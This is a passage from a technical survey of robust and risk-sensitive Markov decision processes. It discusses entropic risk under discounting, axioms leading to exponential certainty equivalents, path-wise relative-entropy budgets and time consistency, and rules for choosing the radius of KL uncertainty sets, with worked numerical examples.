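The first line is the earlier scaling rule with c = γ. The second is the tower property, which holds because the expectation of exp(−γG/λ) is the average of its conditional expectations given s′. Each step into the future thus divides λ by γ. After t periods the risk parameter 1/λ has shrunk by a factor of γ^t, and the recursion is

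v_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ ρ_{λ/γ^(t+1)}[ v_{t+1}(s′) ] ].

Hau and colleagues derived this recursion and proved that, for a finite horizon, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state and time step.

Suppose the planner chooses in every period between a sure payment of 8 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, with the money arriving one period later. Let λ be 5 and γ be 0.9. If λ stays constant, the gamble is worth 7.53 and the planner takes the 8 every time. If the planner instead maximises the certainty equivalent of the whole return, the best plan is to take the 8 twice and gamble from the third decision onwards. By then λ has passed 6.6, where the gamble is worth 8, because discounting has made the later gambles small relative to the total. But if the planner starts again at the third decision with λ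 = 5, taking the 8 is better, so the plan is not time-consistent in this sense.

Since the planner becomes nearly risk-neutral in the distant future, Hau and colleagues use the ordinary optimal policy after some date T and apply the recursion only before it. The resulting loss is at most

γ^(2T) Δ² / (8λ),

where Δ is the range of possible returns. For the machine, with Δ = 100 and λ = 8.81, a T of 46 keeps the loss below 0.01.

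They also tested both forms of discounting on five standard problems, using λ = 2, a horizon of 100 periods and 100,000 simulated runs per policy. They scored each policy by the reward version of the entropic value-at-risk of its return, at a confidence level of 0.9.

| Problem | Risk-neutral | λ constant | λ growing over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | −6.53 | −10.00 | −6.72 |
| Gambler's ruin | 2.29 | 4.76 | 5.19 |
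| Inventory 1 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 50.7 |
| Inventory 2 | 186 | 150 | 178 |
| River swim | 300 | 217 | 217 |

Keeping λ constant never gave the better score of the two, and in four of the five problems it did worse than ignoring risk. This is good evidence against using the nested form to approximate the risk of the whole return. It is little evidence about protection against errors in the transition probabilities, because the simulations used the nominal model.

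The main argument for nesting is consistency over time. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) argues that discounted expected utility, exponential or otherwise, can represent only a limited range of risk preferences, and that nested measures overcome this limitation. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) drops discounting instead. With γ = 1, λ stays constant and the two approaches coincide.

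Discounting also explains the scope of an early equivalence theorem. According to Zhang and colleagues, Osogami (2012) showed that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to solving the robust problem with a relative-entropy penalty, but for a finite horizon without discounting. They say it is unclear whether exponential utility has a similar robust interpretation with discounting. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan identity to whole trajectories gives such an interpretation. The penalty on relative entropy then keeps its full weight λ at every date, while γ^t scales down the damage the adversary can do. Late distortions therefore do less damage for the same penalty, so the planner's caution fades over time. In the soft robust problem, discounting scales down the penalty and the damage together, so the caution stays constant.

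Papers also differ in where they put the penalty within a single update. Hansen and Sargent place it outside the discount factor, which gives

r + min over q of { γE_q[v] + λD(q‖p) } = r + γ ρ_{λ/γ}[ v ].

A stationary policy is still optimal, and only the meaning of λ changes. With γ = 0.9, their λ of 8.81 corresponds to 9.79 in the Bellman equation used here.

### Axioms that lead to the exponential form

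The tower property made the recursion for the whole return possible, and few other criteria have it. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, consider rules that assign a value to every bounded random payoff, at every date, as information arrives. They require that

- a better payoff never has a lower value, and a sure gain of m adds m to the value;
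- any possible loss, taken alone, has a negative value;
- the initial value depends only on the payoff's probability distribution (law invariance);
- replacing a payoff by its value at a later date leaves the initial value unchanged (time consistency).

The only such rules are the exponential certainty equivalents, including the mean and the worst case as limits, and risk-seeking versions with negative λ.

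The proof begins with a small coin toss that wins or loses ε. Adding some constant to the toss brings its value under the rule to zero, and some exponential certainty equivalent also gives zero with the same constant. Kupper and Schachermayer then build a random walk in which each step is such a toss plus the constant. Both rules value the walk, stopped at any bounded time, at its starting point. By choosing when to stop, they can bring the distribution of the walk's final position as close as they like to that of any bounded payoff. Law invariance lets them replace the payoff with the stopped walk, so the two rules must agree on every bounded payoff.

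Among the exponential rules, only the mean and the worst case are coherent. A single KL ball around the distribution of the final payoff gives a coherent, law-invariant rule, so by the theorem it cannot be time-consistent at intermediate radii. Using a ball at every transition restores time consistency but gives up law invariance.

Suppose a single draw yields a payoff of 10 with probability 0.9. The worst-case expected payoff over a relative-entropy ball of radius 0.1 is 7.43. If the payoff instead requires two successive draws to succeed, each with probability √0.9, a ball of radius 0.1 at each draw lowers the worst-case value to 6.80. The exponential certainty equivalent at λ = 8.81 is 8.31 in both cases. Splitting one transition into two therefore lowers the worst-case value unless the modeller also reduces the radius.

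Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that two periods are enough for the exponential result. They also point out that ordinary law invariance is a strong requirement, since it ignores when the uncertainty resolves. If the value may depend on the timing of information as well as on the final distribution, then, under a continuity condition, the time-consistent rules are exactly those that apply a law-invariant risk measure at each step. Nested KL balls with a common radius meet this weaker requirement. For a planner who worries about model error, losing ordinary law invariance is not obviously a defect, because a second uncertain transition is another place where the model may be wrong.

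Economists call the fixed-penalty criterion "multiplier preferences" and derive the exponential form from axioms about how a person ranks options. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, starts from the axioms that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) used for general convex penalties. Under these axioms, the ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and not trivial, and an option that is better in every state ranks higher. A mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. If the person mixes each of two options with the same constant payoff in the same proportion, the size of that constant does not affect which mixture is better. Strzalecki adds a technical continuity condition and Savage's sure-thing principle, under which, if two options pay the same in some event, the amount they pay there should not affect the choice between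 them. When at least three separate events matter to the person, the penalty must then be a multiple of relative entropy.

KL balls violate the sure-thing principle. Let an event B have nominal probability 1/2, and let two options, F and G, both pay x if B occurs. Otherwise F pays 10 or 0 with equal chances, and G pays 4. With a radius of 0.1, the values are:

| Payment in B | F | G |
|---|---|---|
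| x = 4 | 2.97 | 4.00 |
| x = 100 | 31.5 | 30.9 |

The planner switches from G to F because of a payment that both options share. When x is 100, the adversary uses most of the relative entropy it is allowed to make B less likely and has little left to distort F's gamble. With a fixed λ of 8.81, F's gamble outside B has a certainty equivalent of 3.65, so the planner chooses G for every x.

Multiplier preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, so when all the probabilities are subjective, they imply the same choices as expected utility with a more risk-averse utility function. Strzalecki's analysis can separate doubt about the model from risk aversion only with choices that also involve lotteries with known probabilities.

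### A penalty on the planner's own policy

Many reinforcement learning methods use relative entropy for a different purpose, to keep a policy π close to a reference policy π₀. If the actions in one state have values Q(a), the regularised problem is

max over π of { Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π‖π₀) } = λ log Σ π₀(a) exp( Q(a)/λ ).

This is the Donsker–Varadhan identity with V = −Q and the signs reversed, because the planner chooses π to raise the value, whereas the adversary chooses transition probabilities to lower it. The best policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), so it favours higher-value actions. If two actions worth 10 and 0 have reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 9.38 at λ = 8.81, which is above the mean of 9. The robust update gave 8.31 when the same values belonged to successor states and 0.9 and 0.1 were their transition probabilities. A small λ lets the planner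 take the best action here, but in the robust problem it lets the adversary pick the worst successor.

With the positive sign for transitions, the planner is risk-seeking and acts as though favorable transitions were more likely than they are. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) uses this criterion for teams of agents with partial information. For the single-agent case, it reviews a recursion that also contains a positive log-sum-exp over actions. But this recursion evaluates a given policy. The optimal policy is deterministic, whereas a KL penalty on the policy generally makes the optimal policy random.

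A planner can use both penalties at once. Zhang and colleagues note that a regulariser on the policy only changes the reward in their equations, so their equivalence for a given stationary policy still holds. Regularising the policy alone gives weaker protection. According to Zhang and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine link maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for being random, to a lower bound on certain robust objectives but do not establish an exact equivalence.

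## One entropy budget for a whole trajectory, and time consistency

A rectangular set gives the adversary a new relative-entropy budget on every visit to every state. The adversary can use all of these budgets, which is one reason rectangular sets can be very pessimistic. The planner can instead set a single budget for the whole trajectory and let the adversary divide it among the steps. The adversary's choices at different dates then depend on each other, so the set is no longer rectangular. A planner who reconsiders such a set partway through may abandon the original plan, and economists have argued since about 2000 over how much this matters.

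### The chain rule

Let P be the distribution over whole trajectories under the nominal model and some policy, and let Q be the distribution under the adversary's model and the same policy. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. In the ratio of Q to P the action probabilities cancel, and the logarithm of what remains is a sum with one term per step. Averaging under Q gives the chain rule:

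D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ Σ D( q_t ‖ p(·|s_t, a_t) ) ], with the sum running over dates t.

Here q_t is the adversary's distribution for the next state, given the history so far. The relative entropy of the path is therefore the expected sum of the one-step relative entropies.

The expectation is under Q, not P. A distortion that applies only after some event therefore uses little of the entropy budget if the event is unlikely under Q, and the adversary can make the event unlikely.

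If every step has its own limit δ, the relative entropy of a path with T steps is at most Tδ, so a path ball of radius Tδ contains every model in the rectangular set, and usually many more.

### Two steps and one budget

Suppose a system takes two steps, each of which fails independently with nominal probability 0.1. The planner has no decisions to make, and the adversary tries to maximise the expected number of failures, which is nominally 0.2. With a budget of 0.1 at each step, the adversary can raise each failure probability to 0.257, which raises the expected number of failures to 0.514.

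Now the two steps share a budget of 0.1. The worst case multiplies the probability of a trajectory with N failures by a factor proportional to exp(N/λ), by the Donsker–Varadhan identity applied to trajectories. This factor is a product of one term per step, so the steps remain independent and each uses half the budget. The failure probability rises to about 0.207 at each step, which gives 0.413 expected failures.

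The figure is lower because the total budget is smaller; separate budgets of 0.05 would also give 0.413. Sharing a budget matters when the stakes vary along the path. Suppose damage occurs only if there are two failures in a row, an event with nominal probability 0.01.

| | 0.05 at each step | 0.1 at each step | 0.1 for the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.413 | 0.514 | 0.413 |
| Probability of two failures | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.081 |

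For two failures in a row, a budget of 0.1 for the whole path gives a worse worst case than a budget of 0.1 at each step. The adversary raises the probability of a first failure to 0.164 and that of a second failure after it to 0.49. After a first success it leaves the second step unchanged, because two failures in a row are no longer possible. The distortion after a first failure has a relative entropy of 0.49, almost five times the whole budget, but it is weighted by the 0.164 probability of that failure.

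### An allowance that depends on states and actions

Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, apply a path budget to the noise in a discrete-time system. Their allowance is a constant plus an expected cost of states and controls:

D(Q‖P) ≤ d + E_Q[ Σ f(s_t, a_t) ], with d > 0 and f ≥ 0.

The second term covers modelling errors that grow with the system's own signals. For example, the error from ignoring a nonlinearity may be negligible near the operating point and large far from it. For Gaussian noise with unit variance, shifting the mean by m gives a relative entropy of m²/2, half the energy of the shift. As Petersen explains, the constraint therefore covers unmodelled feedback whose output has no more energy than its input, while d allows for additional disturbances.

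The adversary can increase its own allowance because the expected cost is taken under Q. In the two-step example, let d be 0.05 and let each failure add 0.1. The allowance is then 0.07 under the nominal model and 0.09 in the worst case, where the failure probability is 0.201 at each step.

To solve the problem for a fixed policy with total reward G, the planner attaches a multiplier λ to the constraint and applies the Donsker–Varadhan identity to whole trajectories. The robust value is

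max over λ > 0 of { ρ_λ[ G − λ Σ f(s_t, a_t) ] − λd },

where ρ_λ[X] = −λ log E_P[exp(−X/λ)], as before. The planner also maximises over policies, and the order of two maximisations does not matter. It is therefore enough to fix λ, solve a risk-sensitive problem under the nominal model, and repeat for other values of λ. Without discounting, the tower property gives the recursion for each λ:

v_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − λ f(s, a) + ρ_λ[ v_{t+1}(s′) ] ].

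The state-dependent part of the allowance thus acts as a charge of λf on actions and states where the model is doubtful.

For a fixed policy, the objective is concave in λ, but the maximum over policies may not be. In the earlier choice between a sure 8 and a gamble on 10 and 0, with a budget of 0.1, the maximized objective has one peak of 8 as λ approaches zero and another of 7.43 at λ = 8.81. A bisection could stop at the lower peak, so the planner should try a wide range of values of λ.

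As with a single KL ball, exactness depends on some model using less than its full allowance, and the nominal model again does so. Petersen's overview checks this condition with a point mass, which fails because its relative entropy is infinite, but the result holds if the nominal model is used instead. Petersen also assumes that the adversary can make the expected cost arbitrarily large, which rules out λ = 0. Costs are bounded in a finite problem, so the search over λ has to include the limit as λ → 0.

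The reduction also works when the planner sees only noisy measurements of the state, because engineers had already solved the corresponding risk-sensitive problem. An older approach, which bounded the energy of the disturbances directly, was tractable only when the planner could observe the full state.

This convenience makes the worst case more pessimistic. In one of Petersen's examples, the cost is half the square of a standard normal variable, which averages 0.5. An adversary who can shift the mean by at most 1 can raise that average to 1. The smallest relative-entropy ball containing those shifted distributions has a worst-case average of 1.57, because it also contains distributions with a larger variance.

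### Reopening the set after a failure

In the earlier example, the planner counts failures and has a path budget of 0.1. In the original worst case, the second step fails with probability 0.207, whether or not the first step failed. If the first step fails, the planner updates every model in the original set by Bayes' rule and looks for the new worst case.

One model in the set gives the first failure a probability of only 0.01 but makes a second failure certain after it. After a first success, this model agrees with the nominal one. Its relative entropy is

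0.01 log(0.01/0.1) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 log(1/0.1) ≈ −0.023 + 0.094 + 0.023 = 0.094,

which is within the budget. The worst-case probability of a second failure has jumped from 0.207 to 1.

Before the first step, this model implies 0.119 expected failures, fewer than the nominal 0.2. It becomes the worst case only after an event that has probability 0.01 under the model.

The jump can make the planner abandon the original plan. Suppose the planner can pay 0.5 after a first failure to prevent a second one. At the start, the best plan is not to pay. After a first failure, the planner who has reopened the set pays, because 0.5 is less than the certain loss of 1 from not paying.

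### The argument for separate limits

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, treat such reversals as a reason to restrict the set of models. Their main premises are that

- after any history, a person's ranking of plans depends only on what can still happen;
- after any history, the person ranks plans by their worst expected utility over some set of models;
- if two plans agree up to now and one is at least as good in every situation that can arise next period, it is at least as good now (dynamic consistency).

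Together with two more technical axioms, these premises hold exactly when the set is rectangular and the person updates each model in it by Bayes' rule. A path ball is not rectangular. Chen and Epstein, working in continuous time, had already proposed separate limits for each date and event, and a KL ball at each step is one way to set them. Epstein and Schneider mention this option and also suggest enlarging the path ball to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. They distinguish the set of models that a person considers possible from the set that represents the person's choices, which may be larger.

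Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had used path budgets in macroeconomics and called the resulting criterion "constraint preferences". In their version the planner does carry out the original optimal plan. Epstein and Schneider reply that carrying out the plan is a weak test, since a Bayesian who believes only the worst-case model would do the same. They also object that the planner's later behaviour depends on events that did not happen. In their example, two savers have the same wealth and face the same prices for everything that can still occur, but they make different choices because prices differed in an event that is now impossible.

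In the two-step example, suppose that failure at the second step costs 5 instead of 1 if the first step also failed. The adversary then reserves most of its remaining budget for that case. After a first-step success, the worst-case probability of failure at the second step is 0.138, compared with 0.207 in the original version, although the planner faces the same risk from that point on in both.

Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency can be a poor requirement. They take the urn that Iyengar used, in which 30 of the 90 balls are red, and suppose that between 15 and 45 of the others are blue and the rest are green. A bet on "blue or green" wins with a known probability of 2/3, while a bet on "red or green" may win with a probability as low as 1/2, so most people would prefer the first. If the planner first learns whether the ball is green, the smallest rectangular enlargement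 reverses this ranking, because the worst-case probability of winning is 0.44 for "blue or green" and 0.50 for "red or green". Epstein and Schneider know of no such counterintuitive choice for relative-entropy sets but admit they cannot rule one out.

### Carrying the remaining budget forward

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, answer that the planner should not reopen the original set. Part of the budget has gone on earlier distortions, and only the remainder, which they call continuation entropy, should be available from now on. With b as the remaining budget, their recursion is

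V(s, b) = max over a, min over q and b′ of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ q(s′) V(s′, b′(s′)) ],

subject to D(q‖p) + γ Σ q(s′) b′(s′) = b.

The adversary chooses a distribution q for the next state and, before seeing which state occurs, assigns a remaining budget b′(s′) to each possible state s′. Future relative entropy is discounted, so a permanent distortion can fit within a finite budget. In the two-step example, which has no discounting, the adversary uses 0.05 at the first step and leaves 0.05 for the second after either outcome. The worst-case probability of a second failure then stays at 0.207.

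At the adversary's optimum, a little more budget would do the same harm in every possible next state, since otherwise the adversary would move budget between them. The multiplier λ is therefore constant along the path, and the planner can drop b and solve the fixed-penalty problem of the previous section. With a path budget on discounted relative entropy, a single λ that depends on the starting state and the initial budget replaces the different λ that separate KL balls needed at each state and action.

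Hansen and Sargent object to reopening the set because they see "very little appeal" in distorting the probabilities of events that have already happened. The two-step example supports them, since the model that causes the jump to certainty does so only by assigning the observed failure a probability near zero.

They accept that their approach requires a commitment to the remaining budget, but note that separate limits also require a commitment, and that neither theory explains where the commitment comes from. They also accept that the budget depends on unrealised events, and compare it to a consumer's habits, which make present preferences depend on past consumption. They concede, however, that habits follow mechanically from that consumption, whereas the remaining budget does not follow mechanically from the past. They are unsure whether a budget chosen for one environment should carry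 over to another.

The choice between separate limits and a single budget for the whole path depends on why the planner doubts the model. If the planner estimated each transition distribution from separate data, the uncertainty about a state should depend on the data for that state, not on what was at stake elsewhere, so separate limits make more sense. A path budget suits a planner who worries that the model is wrong overall in some way that would be hard to detect over the whole run.

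### When the recursion promises too much

Hansen and Sargent assume that, at each step, the order of maximisation and minimisation does not matter. This assumption can fail when the list of actions is finite. Suppose a fair coin sends the planner to one of two states. In the first, the planner chooses between a sure 8 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. In the second, only the gamble is available. An entropy budget of 0.1 covers the coin and the gamble together.

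Always gambling guarantees 7.43, and taking the sure 8 in the first state guarantees 7.34. The recursion with the remaining budget as a state variable gives 7.49, which no policy can guarantee, because the recursion lets the planner see how much budget the adversary has reserved for the first state before choosing an action there. If the policy is fixed in advance, the adversary can put its budget where that policy is vulnerable. Searching over λ gives the correct value of 7.43.

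Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, identified this problem in several reinforcement learning algorithms that carry a remaining risk level from state to state. For entropic value-at-risk, this level plays the role of the remaining budget. The paper proves that a correct recursion of this kind evaluates a fixed policy exactly but can fail when the planner uses it to choose a policy, however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels. The same holds for conditional value-at-risk, although *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which the recursion finds the optimal policy and its true value.

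### How much the rectangular enlargement adds

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, object that the smallest rectangular set containing a path ball is far too large. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, prove this in a two-period model. Suppose an event has nominal probability π. Ruling it out uses −log(1 − π) of relative entropy. If the budget δ is larger than that, the adversary can make the event almost impossible and spend what is left on distortions after it. Those distortions cost almost nothing, because they almost never apply. The enlarged set therefore places no limit on what follows any event with

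π < 1 − exp(−δ).

For δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.095. A failure at the first step has nominal probability 0.1, just above the threshold, so the enlarged set limits the relative entropy of the second step to 3.03. This limit has no effect, because making failure certain requires only 2.30. The worst case over the enlarged set is 0.71 expected failures, compared with 0.41 for the path ball and 0.51 for separate budgets of 0.1. After 23 steps, even a history with no failures has a nominal probability below 0.095, so the enlarged set allows any distribution at the next step.

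This is a strong argument against enlarging the path ball, but not against separate limits for each step, because a planner can set a radius for each step directly without constructing the path ball.

Hansen and colleagues also describe a compromise: the planner first solves the path problem, then imposes the resulting one-step relative entropies as separate limits. This is exact if the limits are the same in every event at a given date. Otherwise, the adversary can steer the system towards events with looser limits, which would have used up part of a path budget. Hansen and Sargent had already warned in 2001 that the two approaches would typically lead to different decisions.

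### Structured models with a penalty around them

Hansen and Sargent's later work moves away from a fixed path budget. In *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, they accept that worst-case beliefs about states the planner cannot observe may be inconsistent over time. By 2022 they describe dynamic inconsistency as an undesirable feature of max-min preferences and look for a criterion that avoids it.

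Their 2022 proposal separates two kinds of doubt. The planner first lists a set of structured models, which have a few parameters that may vary over time, and makes this set rectangular. This part follows Epstein and Schneider. The planner also suspects that every structured model is slightly wrong, and so considers unstructured models near them, subject to a relative-entropy penalty instead of a limit. Hansen and Sargent work in continuous time, but the corresponding discrete update is

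v(s) = max over a, min over p in 𝒫(s, a), of [ r(s, a) − γλ log E_p[ exp(−v/λ) ] ],

where 𝒫(s, a) contains the next-state distributions of the structured models. If the structured models in the running example put the probability of the bad state anywhere between 0.1 and 0.15, the certainty equivalent at λ = 8.81 is 7.58. It was 8.31 with 0.1 as the only structured model.

Hansen and Sargent prefer the two-part criterion to a large rectangular set partly because they want to check whether the worst case is believable, a test they take from the statistician I. J. Good. Once the set is enlarged, the worst-case model may be one that the planner never considered possible. The resulting plan may be inadmissible, meaning that some other plan does at least as well under every model the planner considers possible and strictly better under at least one. With the two-part criterion, the planner can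 examine the worst structured model separately from the distortion around it.

The proposal is dynamically consistent, but the planner must now choose both the structured set and λ. Because λ is a fixed penalty per unit of relative entropy, the adversary's distortions again grow with the stakes, as with the exponential certainty equivalent.

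## Choosing the radius of the ball

All the methods so far take the radius δ as given. A planner can want a positive radius for two reasons, which call for different values. The first is statistical error. If the factory has run the machine hard only a few dozen times, the true breakdown probability may differ from the observed 0.3, but this error shrinks as the factory records more runs. The second is that the policy will operate in a different environment from the one that produced the data. If the factory moves the machine to a dustier site, it can't learn the effect of the dust from even a million observations at the old site.

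Theoretical work usually leaves the choice to the user. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, treats the radius as a prescribed number.

### From a confidence level to a radius

Iyengar gives a rule for statistical error. Suppose that the planner records n transitions from one state under one action. Let q be the true next-state distribution and p the observed frequencies. When the two are close, relative entropy is about half the chi-square divergence, as noted earlier:

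D(q‖p) ≈ ½ Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x).

Multiplying the right-hand side by 2n gives a version of Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic. For large n, this statistic has approximately a chi-square distribution with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where |S| is the number of possible successors. One degree of freedom is lost because the frequencies must sum to one. Therefore

n D(q‖p) → ½ χ², with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom.

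Let F⁻¹(ω) be the number that such a chi-square variable stays below with probability ω. The KL ball then contains the true distribution with probability of about ω if

δ = F⁻¹(ω) / (2n).

At 95% confidence with two possible successors, F⁻¹ is 3.84 and δ is 1.92/n, so a radius of 0.1 corresponds to about 19 observations. With 100 possible successors, F⁻¹ is 123.2, and the same radius corresponds to about 616 observations. The radii of 0.087 and 0.012 in the machine example correspond to about 22 hard runs and 160 gentle ones.

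The approximation is good only if every possible successor appears many times. Suppose the true breakdown probability is 0.1 and the planner records 19 runs. With probability 0.135 there are no breakdowns, and the KL ball then contains only the estimate. The ball also excludes the true distribution if there are six or more breakdowns, so its actual coverage is about 86%. The figure of 616 has the same problem. Even if all 100 successors are equally likely, there is a 19% chance that at least one never appears, and this chance is higher for any other distribution.

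Nilim and El Ghaoui mention resampling as another way to set the size of their likelihood region. The planner draws many artificial records from the observed one and measures how much the estimates vary. This avoids the chi-square approximation, but an artificial record cannot contain a successor state missing from the observed one.

### One expected value instead of a whole distribution

The robust Bellman update needs a valid bound for only one value function V, so the ball does not have to contain the true distribution. It is sufficient that the worst-case expectation of V over the ball is no higher than the true expectation. A ball that contains the true distribution satisfies a stronger condition, because it gives a valid bound for every value function at once.

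The difference is large when there are many successors. Under the earlier small-radius approximation, the robust expectation is about σ√(2δ) below the nominal mean, where σ is the standard deviation of V. With 100 successors, Iyengar's radius makes this reduction 11.1σ/√n, or about eleven standard errors of the estimated mean. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends only 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Matching that interval requires δ = 1.92/n, which is Iyengar's radius for two successors.

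Empirical likelihood theory, which Art Owen introduced in 1988, makes this argument precise. As Kuhn and colleagues recount in their survey, a divergence ball around the observed frequencies gives an asymptotically exact confidence interval for a mean when the radius comes from a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, however many outcomes there are. (Their formula for the radius omits the factor ½ that relative entropy requires.) Lam proved a similar result for the optimal value of a one-stage decision problem, under regularity conditions. A planner who needs only a lower bound can use a still smaller radius of 1.35/n, because the lower end of a 90% interval is too high only 5% of the time.

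In a Markov decision process, the planner computes V from the same data used to estimate the frequencies, so V is not fixed in advance. This matters less as the data accumulate and V stabilizes. With few observations, the smaller radius is a reasonable approximation but has no guarantee.

### Bayesian sets

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, also argue that covering the whole distribution is unnecessarily strict. Their sets limit the sum of absolute differences from the nominal model, not relative entropy, but the argument about coverage is the same. A standard set of this type, based on Hoeffding's inequality, has radius

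√( (2/n) log( S A 2^S / η ) ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and η is the allowed probability of failure. The factor 2^S comes from controlling the error for every subset of the states. A planner who knew in advance how the states rank by value could replace 2^S with S. With 100 states, 10 actions and η = 0.05, this reduces the number of observations needed for a given radius by a factor of about 5.5.

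Petrik and Russell then use prior knowledge. The planner chooses a prior over transition models, updates it with the data and draws many models from the posterior. The simpler of their two methods centres the set on the posterior mean and uses the smallest radius that excludes less than a fraction η/(SA) of the draws. The set can be much smaller if the prior is informative, but it still covers the whole distribution.

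The other method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), adapts the sets to the value function:

1. Start with some value function v. For each state and action, compute the expected next value under every posterior draw, and find the level g that only a fraction η/(SA) of the draws fall below.
2. Build a small set that contains at least one model with an expected next value of g or less.
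3. Solve the robust problem with these sets. If the sets also pass the test in step 2 for the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise, add that value function to a list, rebuild the sets to pass for everything on the list, and solve again.

The final set may exclude most of the plausible models, because it has to contain only one model that is bad enough for the value function in use. Petrik and Russell describe the search as heuristic but prove that the final bound holds with the required posterior probability, which is only as reliable as the prior.

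The same idea works for a KL ball. For one value function, the radius is the smallest relative entropy that lowers the expected value to g, and Ho and colleagues give a formula for it. Suppose the factory records 20 hard runs with six breakdowns and starts from a uniform prior. The posterior mean of the breakdown probability is 0.32, and there is a 5% chance that the true probability exceeds 0.49. The relative entropy between the distributions with these two probabilities gives a radius of about 0.06, compared with about 0.10 under Iyengar's rule.

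### Confidence for all states at once

A 95% guarantee on the robust value requires more than 95% confidence for each state-action pair. The simplest solution is to divide the allowed failure probability by the number of pairs, as Petrik and Russell do. With 100 states and 10 actions, each set then needs a confidence level of 99.995%. The table gives the approximate number of observations per pair at which the large-sample rules produce a radius of 0.1.

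| What the sets must cover | Two successors | 100 successors |
|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution, one pair | 19 | 616 |
| Whole distribution, all 1,000 pairs | 82 | 820 |
| One expected value, one pair | 19 | 19 |
| One expected value, all 1,000 pairs | 82 | 82 |

Joint confidence more than quadruples the required radius with two successors, but increases it by only a third when the sets must cover a whole distribution over 100 successors. Most of the radius then comes from the number of successors rather than the confidence level.

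Assuming that the estimation errors are independent would barely loosen the requirement, since 0.99995 to the power of 1,000 is also about 95%. The requirement is still stricter than necessary, because when a planner's sets narrowly miss the true transition probabilities in a few states, there is usually slack in many others.

### Iyengar's stopping problem

Iyengar tested relative-entropy sets on an optimal stopping problem. In each period, the planner either stops and collects a reward that depends on the state, or continues at a cost. He generated a random Markov chain with 100 states and at most 40 successors per state, with random rewards and costs and a horizon of 10 periods. He then simulated a path of one million steps, estimated the transition probabilities from it, and computed robust policies at confidence levels from 5% to 95%.

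At 95%, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy on the estimated chain, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. Results were similar with up to 80 successors per state, and with 200 states and a horizon of 20. Iyengar suggests that the robust policy does well on both measures because it differs from the ordinary policy in only a few critical states. He calls the experiments "quite preliminary".

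Each policy is optimal for its own criterion, which fixes the directions of these differences, so only their sizes are informative. The 15% loss is large for such small sets. A million steps give about 10,000 visits per state, for which the rule with 99 degrees of freedom gives a radius of only 0.006. The 95% level applies to each row of the transition matrix separately, so if the errors in different rows are independent, the probability that all 100 sets contain the true transition probabilities is only 0.6%.

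The ratio of 2.5 is harder to interpret. It can be large simply because the ordinary policy's worst-case value is close to zero. The printed formula for that value is presumably a misprint, because it lets the planner choose again between stopping and continuing at every step, which would make the ratio exactly 1. Most importantly, Iyengar did not compare the two policies on the chain that generated the data, so the experiment does not show whether the robust policy would have earned more in the true environment.

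### Detection-error probabilities

Confidence levels describe sampling error, but a planner may also suspect that the model is wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use detection-error probabilities to keep the amount of robustness empirically plausible. The planner computes the worst-case model for a trial radius, then supposes that n observations all come from either the nominal or the worst-case model, with equal probability. The detection-error probability is the chance that the model with the higher likelihood is the wrong one.

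A probability near one half means that the worst-case model remains plausible. A probability near zero means that the existing record would almost certainly have exposed the worst-case model, so the radius is too large. For breakdown probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the detection-error probability is 26% after 10 runs, 7% after 50 and 2% after 100. When the models are close, it is approximately

Φ( −√(nD/2) ),

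where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and D is the relative entropy per observation. A radius of 1.92/n, the 95% radius for two successors, corresponds to a detection-error probability of about 16%.

The same calculation quantifies the earlier objection that a rectangular set lets every row take its least favourable values at once. Suppose there are 100 states with two successors each, and the adversary moves every row to the edge of its 95% set. A statistician who sees the data for only one row would choose the wrong model 16% of the time, but one who sees all the data would almost never be wrong, because the relative entropies add across rows.

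Detection-error probabilities computed from past data cannot bound the size of a change that begins only at deployment. The planner can instead let n be the number of observations that will be available after deployment. The planner will soon detect a large change from these observations and can then revise the policy. Smaller changes can persist undetected, so the radius should cover them. This reasoning fails if a large change can cause irreparable damage before anyone detects it.

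### Requiring errors to vanish at a given rate

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, set the radius by a different criterion. A planner estimates the expected cost of a decision from n independent observations with finitely many possible outcomes. The probability that the expected cost exceeds the estimate must fall at an exponential rate of at least r as n grows, whatever the true distribution. The sample average doesn't meet this criterion, because it can be too low about half the time however large n is.

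Let p be the observed frequencies. Van Parys and colleagues prove that, among all estimates that are continuous functions of p, the least pessimistic one that passes is the worst-case cost over the reverse set, which contains all models q with D(p‖q) ≤ r.

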